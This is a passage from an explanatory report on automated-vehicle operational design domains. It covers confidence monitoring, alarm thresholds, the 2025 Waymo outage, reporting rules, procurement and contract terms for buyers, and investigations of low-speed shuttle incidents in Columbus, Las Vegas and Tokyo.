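2. Start from a hazard and trace its causes in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events are enough to produce the hazard alone and which do so only together.
3. Turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first tables, and simulations can refine them.
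4. Add evidence about the neural network: how well its training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain it is under Monte Carlo dropout, and how it performed in tests.
5. While the car drives, enter the current conditions and calculate how confident the system can be that the detector is working safely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector is adequate 98% of the time in dry weather and 90% in rain, and that it rains 20% of the time. Without a weather reading, the network's confidence in the detector is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% = 96.4%. When the rain sensor detects rain, that confidence falls to 90%. If the sensor then fails while it is still raining, the confidence rises back to 96.4%, because the network again averages over wet and dry weather. A safe design would treat a missing reading as a fault.

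The researchers ran the network in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather as the car drove. The test produced confidence scores from the weather, road type and the car's speed, which shows that the calculation can run alongside the driving software. The paper reports no rates of false alarms or missed hazards and no comparison with Monte Carlo dropout alone, so it does not establish that adding the weather improves the warnings.

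Its example of ODD limits learned from simulations is also a reason for caution. Two of the printed rules contradict each other on whether a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light and visibility, is inside its ODD. That speed is also odd for a car park. Engineers would need to check learned limits for consistency before a vehicle relied on them.

### False alarms and missed exits

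A monitor that infers a condition needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose the campus shuttle runs 50 laps a day, and one lap in 1,000 takes it outside its ODD in a way that no instrument measures. That is one exit every 20 days. Its engineers could choose between two settings:

| Setting | Laps with a false alarm | Exits detected | Needless stops | Missed exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 99% | One a day | One in 2,000 days |
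| Relaxed | 0.2% | 90% | One in 10 days | One in 200 days |

The cautious setting produces about 20 needless stops for each justified one, so the remote operator may start to dismiss the alarms. The cautious setting does less harm overall only if a missed exit from the approved conditions is more than 200 times as harmful as a needless stop. That is plausible on a quiet campus, where a needless stop causes a minute's delay. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, a needless stop could kill someone, which favours the relaxed setting.

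A better signal can reduce both errors, but good signals are hard to find. The European Commission tested two simple ones on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83%. Since normal driving is far more common than crashing, most alarms based on either measure alone would be false.

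Waiting to confirm a departure reduces false alarms but delays the response. The EU's exception for brief positioning errors applies only to self-parking cars.

### When stopping causes the danger

A stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, and on the campus shuttle's single-lane road the ambulance could not get past. The European Commission therefore requires a vehicle to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road.

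The UN rules are weaker on this point. SAE International observed in April 2026 that the text requires no report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe location, or when conflicts with other road users occur during the stop (GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) summarises the proposal). In July, the drafting group removed wording about the choice of location from its guidance. It postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision before the vehicle has moved away, and until it decides, a manufacturer could record a stop on a tram track as successful.

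A power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when many vehicles stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there. Fortune (2025) reported that some halted at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

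According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

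A simple model shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose an outage affects 100 cars, each of which needs a confirmation every 15 minutes of driving, and the remote staff can answer four requests a minute. The cars make 6.7 requests a minute at first, so a queue forms. It stops growing when 40 cars are waiting, because the other 60 make only four requests a minute. By then, each car waits about ten minutes for an answer. In an outage half the size, 50 cars would make only 3.3 requests a minute, and the staff could keep up. Waymo likewise says its procedure had worked in smaller outages.

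There may also have been a communications problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

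Each car may have been inside its ODD throughout. The assumption that failed was that remote staff would answer quickly however many cars in the fleet asked for help. A monitor in each car cannot detect a growing queue of requests, so the operator needs to monitor the whole fleet and stop sending out more cars once unanswered requests pass a set limit. The campus shuttle's ODD has a similar gap, since it sets no limit on how long the operator may take to reply. In October 2026, the UK suggested that the UN working group consider rules for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

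### What the vehicle records and the manufacturer reports

Investigators need a record of what happened before a stop or a crash. Under the 2022 EU regulation, the vehicle records collisions, faults, emergency manoeuvres, safe stops and requests to and from a remote operator, among other events. Each entry includes the position, the time to within a second and, where appropriate, the reason. It also includes the software version, so engineers can compare records from before and after an update. As corrected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft GTR submission* (2026), the draft UN technical regulation adds images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

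The manufacturer then has to report some events to the authorities. The EU deadlines depend on the type of event:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A collision with the ADS engaged that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Driving outside the ODD, or failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, if the manufacturer needs to remedy it | One month |
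| A change to the system to deal with a newly found, unreasonable risk | One month |
| Problems with communications, cybersecurity, misuse, maintenance or tampering | Yearly report |

The regulation gives no figure for the damage threshold, so one manufacturer could report a dented door and another only a wrecked car. The yearly report also covers the events in the first three rows, given as rates per hour or per kilometre. The manufacturer must use it to show that the vehicle's record is consistent with the safety performance the authority assessed before sale.

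An event like the San Francisco outage might not require an urgent report under these rules. If nobody was hurt, the cars stayed inside their ODD and they stopped as designed, it would probably appear only among the year's communication problems. Missed ODD exits are another weak point, because the vehicle cannot log an exit it failed to notice. The manufacturer has to look for these exits in other data, for example by comparing the shuttle's trips with records from a nearby weather station.

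The new UN rules also require continuous monitoring and reporting, according to UN News. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes reporting templates that define thresholds for critical events. In September 2026, the UK raised open questions about what a vehicle must record and report after it has stopped, including when it stopped because it left its ODD. A separate proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to analyse every reportable event but would not always require corrective action. This is reasonable for a single needless stop, but when a manufacturer takes no corrective action, the authority should read its reasons.

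### When to suspend, re-test or narrow the ODD

The EU's reporting rules set deadlines but no number of incidents at which a service must stop. The manufacturer and operator should therefore agree on their own triggers before the service starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. For the campus shuttle, they might choose these:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for returning to normal |
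|---|---|---|
| A collision injures someone | Suspend every shuttle with the same software | Engineers find the cause, and the shuttle passes tests based on the event |
| The shuttle drives through 8 mm/h of rain without noticing | Allow it out only on dry days | The gauge and the response at the limit pass new tests |
| Ten or more safe stops in a week, when four is normal | Investigate while the service continues | Engineers explain the increase |
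| The university moves part of the loop | Keep to the unchanged part or suspend the service | A survey finds the new section inside the ODD, and the shuttle passes tests of anything new |
| Engineers change the perception software | Keep the old version in service | The new version passes the old tests as well as those for the change |

The third trigger allows for chance variation. If safe stops occur independently at an average of four a week, ten or more will happen in about one week in 120. At the same average rate, an operator that investigated every week with five or more would investigate more than a third of weeks.

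Narrowing the ODD can keep part of a service running while engineers fix a fault, as when Waymo paused its freeway trips. But a narrower ODD helps only if it excludes the conditions that cause the fault. Restricting the shuttle to dry days would not help if the fault were a scanner that sometimes stopped responding, whatever the weather.

Planned changes to a site also need to be checked. For valet parking, the European Commission requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD while the service is running. Before a car park closes a ramp and reroutes cars, for example, someone has to decide whether the cars can still operate there.

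A software update that removes one danger may add another. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog of confirmation requests, but some of the remote workers' confirmations may have prevented mistakes. Before such an update, engineers could check how often the remote worker disagreed with the car's choice in past requests. If that happened once in 1,000 requests, then 7,000 crossings without confirmation could include up to seven mistakes. The car would also need tests in which a single light had failed, the surrounding streets still had power and other drivers did not expect to stop.

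### Widening the ODD in stages

Suppose the university wants the shuttle to run in rain of up to 7 mm/h instead of 5. The manufacturer could widen the ODD in this order:

1. Test the shuttle on a track in rain of up to 8 mm/h, to leave a margin above the new limit, and find the highest safe speed.
2. Run it without passengers on the real loop in the heavier rain, with a safety operator on board.
3. Give the approval authority the results and get the approval amended.
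4. Carry passengers in the heavier rain with the operator on board, at first outside the lunchtime rush.
5. Remove the operator, and return to the old limit if one of the agreed triggers occurs.

Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem. If the shuttle began running in heavier rain and after dark in the same week, and its safe stops increased, engineers could not easily tell which change was responsible. Even after testing each change separately, they would still have to test heavy rain in the dark before allowing both together.

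Service experience accumulates very slowly for rare conditions. If a shuttle runs 3,500 hours a year and the rain is between 5 and 7 mm/h for 0.5% of that time, it runs for 17.5 hours a year in the new band. A year without a serious incident in that band would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of serious incidents there is below about one per six hours. The case for the wider limit therefore has to rest mainly on the track tests and on an understanding of how rain affects the sensors and brakes. Experience would accumulate faster for a longer evening service, because the shuttle would run for several hours in the dark on every winter day.

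A service can also outgrow its safety arrangements while its ODD stays the same. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests during early deployment, and after the power cut it said it was adapting them to its current scale. An operator that plans to go from 10 shuttles to 100 should rehearse a power cut or network failure at the larger size, with the number of remote staff it intends to employ.

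## What a buyer can require

An approved shuttle can still be wrong for a particular site. A transit agency, airport, hospital or university can check this before signing by comparing the supplier's ODD with the place where the shuttle would run. The buyer also has the most influence then, because suppliers tend to charge for requirements added later.

Two recent public documents show what buyers ask for. In England, West Midlands Combined Authority's *Automated Public Transport Service (APTS) Specification* (2025) is a draft template that other buyers can adapt. Solihull Council's *Welcome to our draft Automated Public Transport Services (APTS) specification* gives spring 2026 as the planned date for the final version. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Call for a Request to Participate* (2026) opened a competition for €20 million of co-funding for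 automated public transport and freight.

### Surveying the site

Suppose a second university wants the campus shuttle. It starts by describing its target operational domain, the conditions on its own roads. HORIBA MIRA wants this description to identify the exact location, for instance by coordinates, because small differences between similar roads can change how a vehicle behaves. For example, an object that no person would notice may reflect radar oddly and confuse the sensors. Railways similarly require human drivers to qualify on each route as well as each type of train.

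The survey should cover a whole year, because a summer survey would miss winter weather and winter clothing, which changes how pedestrians appear in the sensor data. The university could visit the route in term and in vacation, at the first departure, between lectures, at dusk and at the last departure. It could also add several years of weather records and ask its grounds staff where leaves and water collect.

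Short visits can miss irregular events. If a lorry blocks the loop on one weekday in ten, at random, five days of observation have a 59% chance of missing it. Observers would need 29 weekdays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so the university would learn more from a camera left in place for six weeks than from a handful of visits.

The university can then write up the results in the ISO 34503 vocabulary. According to the *Fact Sheet* from prostep ivip, an industry association, one aim of that standard is to let operators and regulators cite minimum ODD attributes when they buy. The entries need numbers so that suppliers can compare them with their own limits. West Midlands Combined Authority's sample target domain includes gradients of up to 10%, so a supplier whose limit is 8% knows that its shuttle falls short. But the sample describes weather in words, with normal operation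 in "light rain" and slower operation in "moderate rain". Moderate rain goes up to 7.6 mm/h in the PAS 1883 bands, and the campus shuttle stops above 5 mm/h, so its supplier could bid in good faith with a shuttle that stops in rain the buyer expects it to handle. The sample also leaves connectivity blank. The authority tells buyers to define every condition themselves, but a hurried buyer may copy the sample.

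### Comparing the site with the ODD

The university next sets each attribute of its target domain beside the supplier's limit. Three rows, with invented survey results, might look like this:

| Attribute | Survey | Supplier's ODD | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge lines | In November, leaves leave only 55% of the lines visible on one 50 m stretch | Visible along 80% of the last 50 m | Safe stop on most autumn days | Change the site: sweep before the first departure and at noon |
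| People ahead | 0.3 per square metre outside the lecture halls, for 20 minutes twice a day | Up to 0.2 per square metre | Safe stop in the crowd | Change the hours: no departures in those periods |
| Time of day | Service wanted from 07:00 to 22:00 | 07:00–19:00 | No service for three hours each evening | Change the system: test it after dark and ask the authority to amend the approval |

Each gap has other possible remedies. The supplier could make the shuttle find its position without edge lines, but would then have to test the new method. The university could fence off a lane outside the lecture halls instead of pausing the service, if there is room.

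Closing one gap can expose another. The ODD also requires at least 20 lux of light, and the survey might find only 12 lux at one bend after dark. Extending the hours would then strand the shuttle at that bend every evening until the university installed another lamp, so someone has to check the whole table again after each change.

A supplier may also offer to close a gap by excluding the condition from the ODD. HORIBA MIRA would forbid this if the vehicle can foreseeably encounter the condition and might have to brake or swerve at once because of it. E-scooters on a campus meet both tests, so the supplier has to include them. Heavy rain is also foreseeable, but the shuttle can respond with a controlled stop, so the supplier may exclude it. The supplier may also exclude very rare hazards, such as a car doing 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, if it has evidence that they are rare.

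### Readiness gates

The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management interviewed public authorities, operators and manufacturers before it asked for bids. Its *Summary Exploratory Discussions Innovation Assignments for Autonomous Vehicles in Public Transport* reports that many favoured starting on closed sites without passengers, then driving between the depot and the first stop, then carrying passengers on bus lanes or business parks, and finally entering mixed traffic. The West Midlands draft moves from simulation and track tests to road trials with a safety driver, then to driverless service. It allows driverless service once the vehicle and service have the necessary authorisations and have "demonstrably met all safety requirements", a phrase the buyer has to turn into figures before anyone can apply it.

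The stages for the second campus could be as follows, again with invented figures. The shuttle moves to the next stage only when it meets the current stage's exit condition.

| Stage | Evidence | Exit condition | Who decides | Ground for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | ODD, safety case with its open doubts, gap table | Every gap has a remedy, an owner and a date | Head of transport | The supplier changes the ODD |
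| Factory and track tests | Wet braking, sensor faults, behaviour at the ODD's limits | Stops at least 0.5 m short of the dummy in all 30 wet runs | Independent assessor | New brakes, sensors or perception software |
| Route tests without passengers | 1,500 laps across all service hours, with a safety operator | In the last 500 laps, no takeover to prevent a collision and no missed ODD exit | Safety officer | A new hazard on the route |
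| Passengers, with an on-board operator | Six months of service, including winter, with a cause for every takeover | No takeover to prevent an injury in the last three months | Safety officer | An injury, or two near misses with the same cause |
| Remote supervision, one shuttle per supervisor | Request logs, monthly breakdown drills | For three months, 95% of requests answered within 30 seconds and staff at the shuttle within 15 minutes in every drill | Safety officer | Either limit missed in any later month |
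| More shuttles per supervisor | Rehearsals with several requests at once | The same limits met for a month at each new number | Safety officer | Either limit missed in any week |

These stages can reveal common faults, but passing them cannot show that deaths will be rare, and the university still needs any permits the law requires. The route tests matter even if the shuttle has run well elsewhere. HORIBA MIRA would accept less new testing on the basis of past service, but wants most whole-vehicle tests to cover the actual route, including tests in a validated digital copy of it. If an approval covers any road with certain characteristics, the law may not require route-specific tests, but a buyer can still write them into the contract.

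Who makes the decision affects how strictly the university applies a gate. Many of the Dutch interviewees said the business case fails while a safety driver remains on board, and some expected operating costs to fall by 25–35% in the long term. A manager responsible for the transport budget therefore has a reason to remove the safety driver early. In the table, a safety officer makes that decision instead.

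Savings also depend on how many shuttles one person can supervise. Suppose each shuttle needs help once an hour on average, at random times, and each request takes two minutes. With three shuttles, about 5% of requests would wait more than 30 seconds because the supervisor was busy with another, which just meets the limit. With four, about 7% would, which exceeds it. Delays would be much longer if many requests arrived together, as in the San Francisco power cut, so the university should rehearse that situation before it adds a shuttle.

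### Figures that mislead

Suppliers often advertise the percentage of distance that their vehicles drive autonomously. If a shuttle's on-board operator takes the controls for 20 m of every 2 km lap to cross a busy junction, the shuttle drives 99% of the distance autonomously but has never crossed the junction by itself. A buyer should ask for a map of where operators took the controls, with the reason at each place.

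Counts of disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over, are just as easy to misread. Suppose two suppliers each run 1,000 laps:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers involving pedestrians | 5 | 20 |
| Pedestrians who crossed ahead | 200 | 4,000 |
| Takeovers per crossing | 1 in 40 | 1 in 200 |

Supplier A had a quarter as many takeovers as the other supplier because it tested during the vacation, when fewer pedestrians were crossing. Per pedestrian who crossed, its operators took over five times as often. The buyer also needs to know the cause of each takeover, since a cautious operator may take over when the shuttle would have stopped anyway. The buyer should ask the supplier to replay each takeover in simulation and report how many would have ended in a collision if the operator had not acted. It should also ask what instructions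 the operators had, because a supplier can lower its count by telling them to wait longer before taking over.

Failures that happened to do no harm don't appear in a record of collisions. If the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, HORIBA MIRA would record a near miss. The supplier has to look for such failures, for example by having people label a sample of the recorded video and comparing their labels with what the shuttle detected.

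Official documents have similar weaknesses. The West Midlands Combined Authority lists an "Accident / Incident / Near Miss Rate" among its performance measures but defines it as a count, without dividing by distance, hours or passengers. A service that ran half as often would therefore tend to look safer.

### What tenders ask of bidders

The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management requires candidates for public transport to guarantee at least two vehicles within two years and to show recent experience of running passenger services. They must also prove that they have applied for vehicle approval in the past three years, and give the authority's contact details so that the ministry can check. A pending application is enough, so a company can meet this requirement before any authority has found its vehicle safe.

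If more than 15 candidates for public transport qualify, the ministry ranks them by points. They can earn up to 20 points for having Dutch clients lined up, 10 for the number of vehicles they promise, and 10 for having driven an autonomous vehicle commercially and on a public road. The points for driving experience don't depend on distance, crashes or whether a safety driver was on board, so a company that ran one small service could score as highly as one with a large fleet and an excellent record. The ranking only produces a shortlist. The ministry leaves service levels, quality assurance and risk management to later negotiations, where it could still ask for better evidence.

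The West Midlands draft puts more weight on performance. Suppliers go through up to five stages of demonstration before they may bid for the full service, and the first suggested milestone is proving that the technology works within the specified conditions. This protects the buyer from choosing a persuasive bid that fails on the road, but demonstrations cost suppliers money before they have won a contract. A buyer could share the cost, as the Dutch ministry does by paying selected candidates €10,000 towards the negotiations.

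For a smaller purchase, Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *AV Shuttle Requirements Conformance Matrix* (2022) offers a simpler model. The agency, which manages transport on an island in San Francisco Bay, made bidders respond to its numbered requirements one by one in a locked spreadsheet, which makes an unanswered requirement easy to spot. The agency also allowed plenty of time for a nine-month demonstration (Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency, 2022). Its *Request for Proposals for Autonomous Shuttle Services* (2022) gave an expected duration of 30 months and a budget of $825,000.

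Buyers can also share a contract. Jacksonville Transportation Authority's *JTA Board Approves Shortlist for Statewide Procurement of Autonomous Transit Vehicles* (2024) announced one with three suppliers that any US body could use. Buyers who share a contract don't each have to run a tender, but a supplier that suits Jacksonville may not suit a town with snow, so every buyer still needs its own gap table.

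### Contract terms

The West Midlands draft requires the operator to be able to supply video and driving-system data from any time in the previous 28 days, a period that buyers can change. A passenger who complains after five weeks would be too late, so the contract should also require the operator to keep data from any reported event until the investigation ends. The draft gives the buyer ownership of data on road conditions and traffic. The Dutch interviewees wanted future contracts to settle who owns the other data and who may publish results, because confidential approval reports already limit what they can share.

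The draft requires the operator to report every accident, incident and near miss, however minor. But it leaves "near miss" to be defined after the award and sets no deadline for notice. A buyer would do better to agree the definition and the deadlines before signing. It might ask for a phone call within an hour of an injury and a written report within two working days of a near miss.

The draft also requires the operator to share details of any change to the driving software before making it, under a change-control process the parties have not yet defined. A university cannot judge the code, but it can ask which tests the supplier repeated and which stage of the gate table the new version must return to. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with same-day notice.

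An availability requirement needs careful wording, because a supplier could meet it while passengers go without a shuttle for a quarter of the day. Suppose the supplier promises that the shuttle will run for 98% of the time that conditions are within its ODD. The second university wants 15 hours of service a day, but the shuttle cannot run for the last three until the supplier extends the ODD, and it also pauses for 40 minutes because of the lecture crowds. That leaves 11 hours 20 minutes, or 76% of the timetable. Running for 98% of that time would cover 74% of the timetable, and bad weather could reduce this further.

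The contract should therefore state both percentages and say who pays for a replacement. West Midlands Combined Authority requires a backup, such as a manually driven service, when conditions are outside the ODD, and wants the operator to test it regularly. Penalties for missed trips should not apply when the shuttle stops correctly at a limit, or the operator will have a financial reason to keep it running.

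A permit can narrow the service further. According to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Backgrounder on Applicable and Foreseen Legal Conditions for the Innovation Assignment*, a Dutch experimental permit lasts at most three years and may restrict the vehicle to a defined ODD. Candidates are responsible for choosing and starting the legal procedure. A buyer should settle in advance whether it can reduce its payments or leave the contract if the permit excludes hours or roads it wanted.

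The last group of terms concerns the site. The West Midlands draft's table of duties makes the buyer responsible for road surfaces, vegetation, markings and signs. A later clause leaves open whether the buyer, the operator or both will maintain the road, vegetation and lines, and another does the same for signals. A buyer that edits only one of these provisions could sign a contract that contradicts itself, and each side could then blame the other if vegetation became overgrown.

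Site duties should be as measurable as the ODD. The university might promise to keep branches at least half a metre from the shuttle's path, repair a failed signal within four hours and give ten working days' notice of roadworks. The supplier would then check the altered route against the ODD and run laps without passengers before service resumes. The draft requires diversions to be agreed in advance and to fit both the ODD and the safety case. If part of the loop is a public road, the university cannot make these promises alone and needs a separate agreement with the highway authority before it signs with the supplier.

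## Slow-speed shuttles in protected environments

A manufacturer can make an automated vehicle's task easier by lowering its speed and keeping other traffic off its route. Shuttles on campuses, at airports and on old railway lines usually have both advantages. Several have still hurt people or hit things, mostly at little more than walking pace.

### What low speed makes easier

The table uses the stopping-distance formula from the campus shuttle example, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, with the same gentle braking of 2.4 m/s² but a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 1 second.

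| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 15 km/h | 2.1 m | 3.6 m | 5.7 m |
| 32 km/h | 4.4 m | 16.5 m | 20.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 40.2 m | 47.1 m |

A vehicle at 50 km/h is 3.3 times as fast as one at 15 km/h but needs 8.3 times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

A slow vehicle therefore needs less sensor range. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a shuttle whose lidars had a range of 40 m in ideal conditions. That is seven times the distance needed for a gentle stop from 15 km/h, but too short for one from 50 km/h. If rain cut the range to 10 m, the shuttle could still stop gently in time from 21 km/h.

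Low speed also limits the harm if the shuttle does not brake at all, since at 15 km/h it has one eleventh of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. But these advantages mainly apply to objects ahead of the shuttle. They help much less when passengers fall, another vehicle hits the shuttle, traffic gets stuck behind it, or people walk into its side.

### Falls inside the vehicle

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile stopped suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger slipped to the floor. According to Smart Columbus (2020), the city's transport technology programme, the shuttle was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) and a slight deviation in the steering triggered the stop. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that an internal safety mechanism had activated the brakes as the shuttle pulled away from a stop.

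The shuttle braked because of its own steering, and nothing held the passenger in place. Neither account suggests that the shuttle had left its ODD or failed to detect anything outside.

Hard braking can make an unbelted passenger slide at any speed. If the coefficient of friction between clothing and seat is 0.3, the passenger starts to slide when braking exceeds about 2.9 m/s². Low speed only shortens the slide. Braking at 6 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph stops in about half a second, which is long enough for someone to fall.

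Within a week, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020). By mid-May, it had set out how they could resume service. Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* reported that NHTSA had accepted six corrective actions and would also review plans from each shuttle's importer. The measures included a software update and seat belts, according to AP, and Inside Unmanned Systems also listed signs and audio announcements.

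EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that trams and subways brake more abruptly. That may be true of a single stop, but passengers' risk also depends on how often stops happen, and a tram driver would not normally make an emergency stop because of a slight steering error. A fair comparison would count falls per passenger trip in each kind of vehicle. Smart Columbus accepted that its changes would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them, so the seat belts were probably the more dependable remedy.

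### A stationary shuttle can still be hit

A shuttle made by the French company Navya had its first collision on 8 November 2017, its first day of public service in Las Vegas. The transport company Keolis ran it on a 0.6-mile loop through ordinary downtown traffic. The planners used only right turns to avoid crossing oncoming traffic. Nevada's licence permitted rain and darkness but excluded fog, snow, ice, highways, residential areas and "complex urban" environments.

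A lorry was reversing into an alley ahead of the shuttle. The NTSB gives this sequence, partly from Navya's own incident report:

1. The shuttle detected the lorry at 45 m and tracked it continuously.
2. It began to slow at 30 m, because its software told it to stop 3 m from any obstacle.
3. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button at 3.1 m, when the shuttle had almost stopped.
4. The lorry kept reversing while the attendant and passengers waved at its driver.
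5. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The NTSB found that this assumption and the driver's decision to reverse into the alley probably caused the collision. It also found that a contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The hand-held controller, which operated both the steering and the horn, was in a storage compartment.

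The shuttle's detection worked in clear, dry weather, but its response after stopping failed. A human driver would probably have sounded the horn within eleven seconds, or reversed if the road behind was clear. A rule that only requires the vehicle to stop is inadequate when the obstacle is moving towards it.

Keolis then told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available. This measure helps only while an attendant is on board. Navya could watch the shuttle's cameras from Lyon but did not drive it remotely, because network delay would have made that unsafe. A driverless service therefore needs a horn that the ADS or a remote supervisor can sound, and a rule for when the shuttle may back away.

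Attendants in Las Vegas also used the controller to steer around stopped vehicles, because the shuttle could not leave its mapped path by itself. A shuttle like this needs frequent human help on a street where delivery vehicles often stop in its path.

A moving shuttle can also hold up traffic. Suppose it drives at 15 km/h along 1 km of road where nobody can safely overtake, and other vehicles would normally travel at 50 km/h. The shuttle takes 4 minutes instead of 1 minute 12 seconds. If 300 vehicles an hour use the road in that direction and none overtakes, about 14 will be queuing behind the shuttle by the end. Some drivers may overtake dangerously, and the shuttle's stopping distance does not affect that risk.

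### People who step close

The Paralympic village in Tokyo was more protected than downtown Las Vegas because its roads were closed to general traffic and Toyota's shuttle buses had some dedicated lanes. On 26 August 2021, one of the buses, moving at about 6 km/h, hit a visually impaired athlete on a crossing and injured the athlete's left leg.

The official investigation is 自動運転車事故調査委員会's *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), by Japan's committee on automated-vehicle accidents. It found that the bus was operating at Level 2, so the operator on board was responsible for watching the road. The operator could start the bus, slow it or make an emergency stop, but could not steer or accelerate it. The committee reconstructed the last half-minute from vehicle data and video:

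| Seconds before the bus stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 28.1 | The sensors detect someone near the crossing, and the bus later slows for it |
| 9.1 | The operator presses "go" just before the bus has fully stopped |
| 4 | The athlete turns towards the crossing as the bus enters it |
| 2.2 | The operator presses "slow down" |
| 1.3 | The sensors detect the athlete within 50 cm of the bus, and it starts normal braking |
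| 1.0 | The athlete is within 30 cm, and the bus starts emergency braking |
| 0 | The bus is stationary, after hitting the athlete |

Pressing "go" restarted the bus and removed the pavement beside the crossing from the zone in which a detected person would trigger braking. The committee thought this exclusion was necessary because guards and waiting pedestrians stood there, and the bus would otherwise have kept stopping. But it meant the system relied on the operator alone to predict whether anyone on the pavement would step out.

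The sensors' side zone was too narrow to make up for a wrong prediction. The athlete was walking at about 1.2 m/s. The bus detected them at 50 cm and took 1.28 seconds to stop, long enough for a person to walk about 1.5 m at that speed. To stop before the athlete reached it, the bus would have needed a side zone about three times as wide, which would have included many people just walking along the pavement.

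The committee blamed a combination of causes. It estimated that the operator reacted 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late, after allowing for normal reaction time. Operators had received about 33 hours of practical training at Toyota's facility and 98 hours of online classes, so more of the same training might not have helped. A guard was signalling for pedestrians to stop but did not call out, and the athlete may not have seen the signal.

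The site plan was also poor. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at every crossing, but the organisers refused, citing cost and other obstacles. Toyota thought this junction needed six guards, but the junction had two volunteers at first, then nobody, and finally two guards. The guards' manual gave the buses priority. The organisers meant priority over other event vehicles, but the security company thought it meant priority over pedestrians as well.

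The detection system, the operator and the site therefore all contributed. The buses returned on 31 August. Another athlete told the committee that the village had been informed of extra guards and louder warning sounds. The committee's longer-term recommendations included signals that blind people can use and separate crossing times for vehicles and pedestrians. These measures address the problem more directly than a faster operator would, because they reduce the need to guess who will step into the road.

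Investigators also lost the bus's detailed sensor data because the operator pressed the emergency stop after the collision, which cut all power before the bus had saved it. Toyota did not provide figures for how quickly each control slowed the bus, and the committee could not establish whether pressing the emergency stop instead of "slow down" would have prevented the collision.

Better manual controls create their own risks. In December 2021, a shuttle in Whitby, Ontario, hit a tree and seriously injured its attendant. Police found that it was in manual mode, so the ADS and its ODD were not the issue. The Las Vegas collision was a reason to make manual control easier to reach, but the Whitby crash shows that manual driving needs its own speed limits, training and tests. 国土交通省's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a collection of cases from Japan's transport ministry, describes damage in trials there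 after drivers made mistakes switching between automated and manual driving, either because they looked away or because they trusted the system too much.

### The standard for slow vehicles on fixed routes

ISO 22737, *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), sets minimum requirements for Level 4 vehicles that follow predefined routes at up to 32 km/h. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick led the experts from 11 countries who wrote the standard. In a statement carried in Future Transport News' *First International Safety Standard for Fully Automated Driving Systems Has Been Published*, the university describes it as the first international safety standard for Level 4 systems.

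A gentle stop from 32 km/h takes about 21 m, nearly four times the distance needed from 15 km/h. Vehicles under the speed ceiling are therefore not all equally safe, and the standard calls for lower speeds in conditions such as rain, fog or ice.

The manufacturer has to define an ODD that specifies at least nine attributes:

1. speed, up to the 32 km/h ceiling;
2. area of use, such as a restricted road or a cycle path;
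3. predefined routes;
4. lighting;
5. weather;
6. road conditions;
7. whether vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, are present;
8. whether stationary obstacles may be in the drivable area;
9. connectivity.

This list includes connectivity and several other items that the EU's list of conditions omits. Under the eighth attribute, the campus shuttle's manufacturer would also have had to consider parked vans. Local authorities, service providers and manufacturers have to define the routes together, which is sensible because each knows about different hazards.

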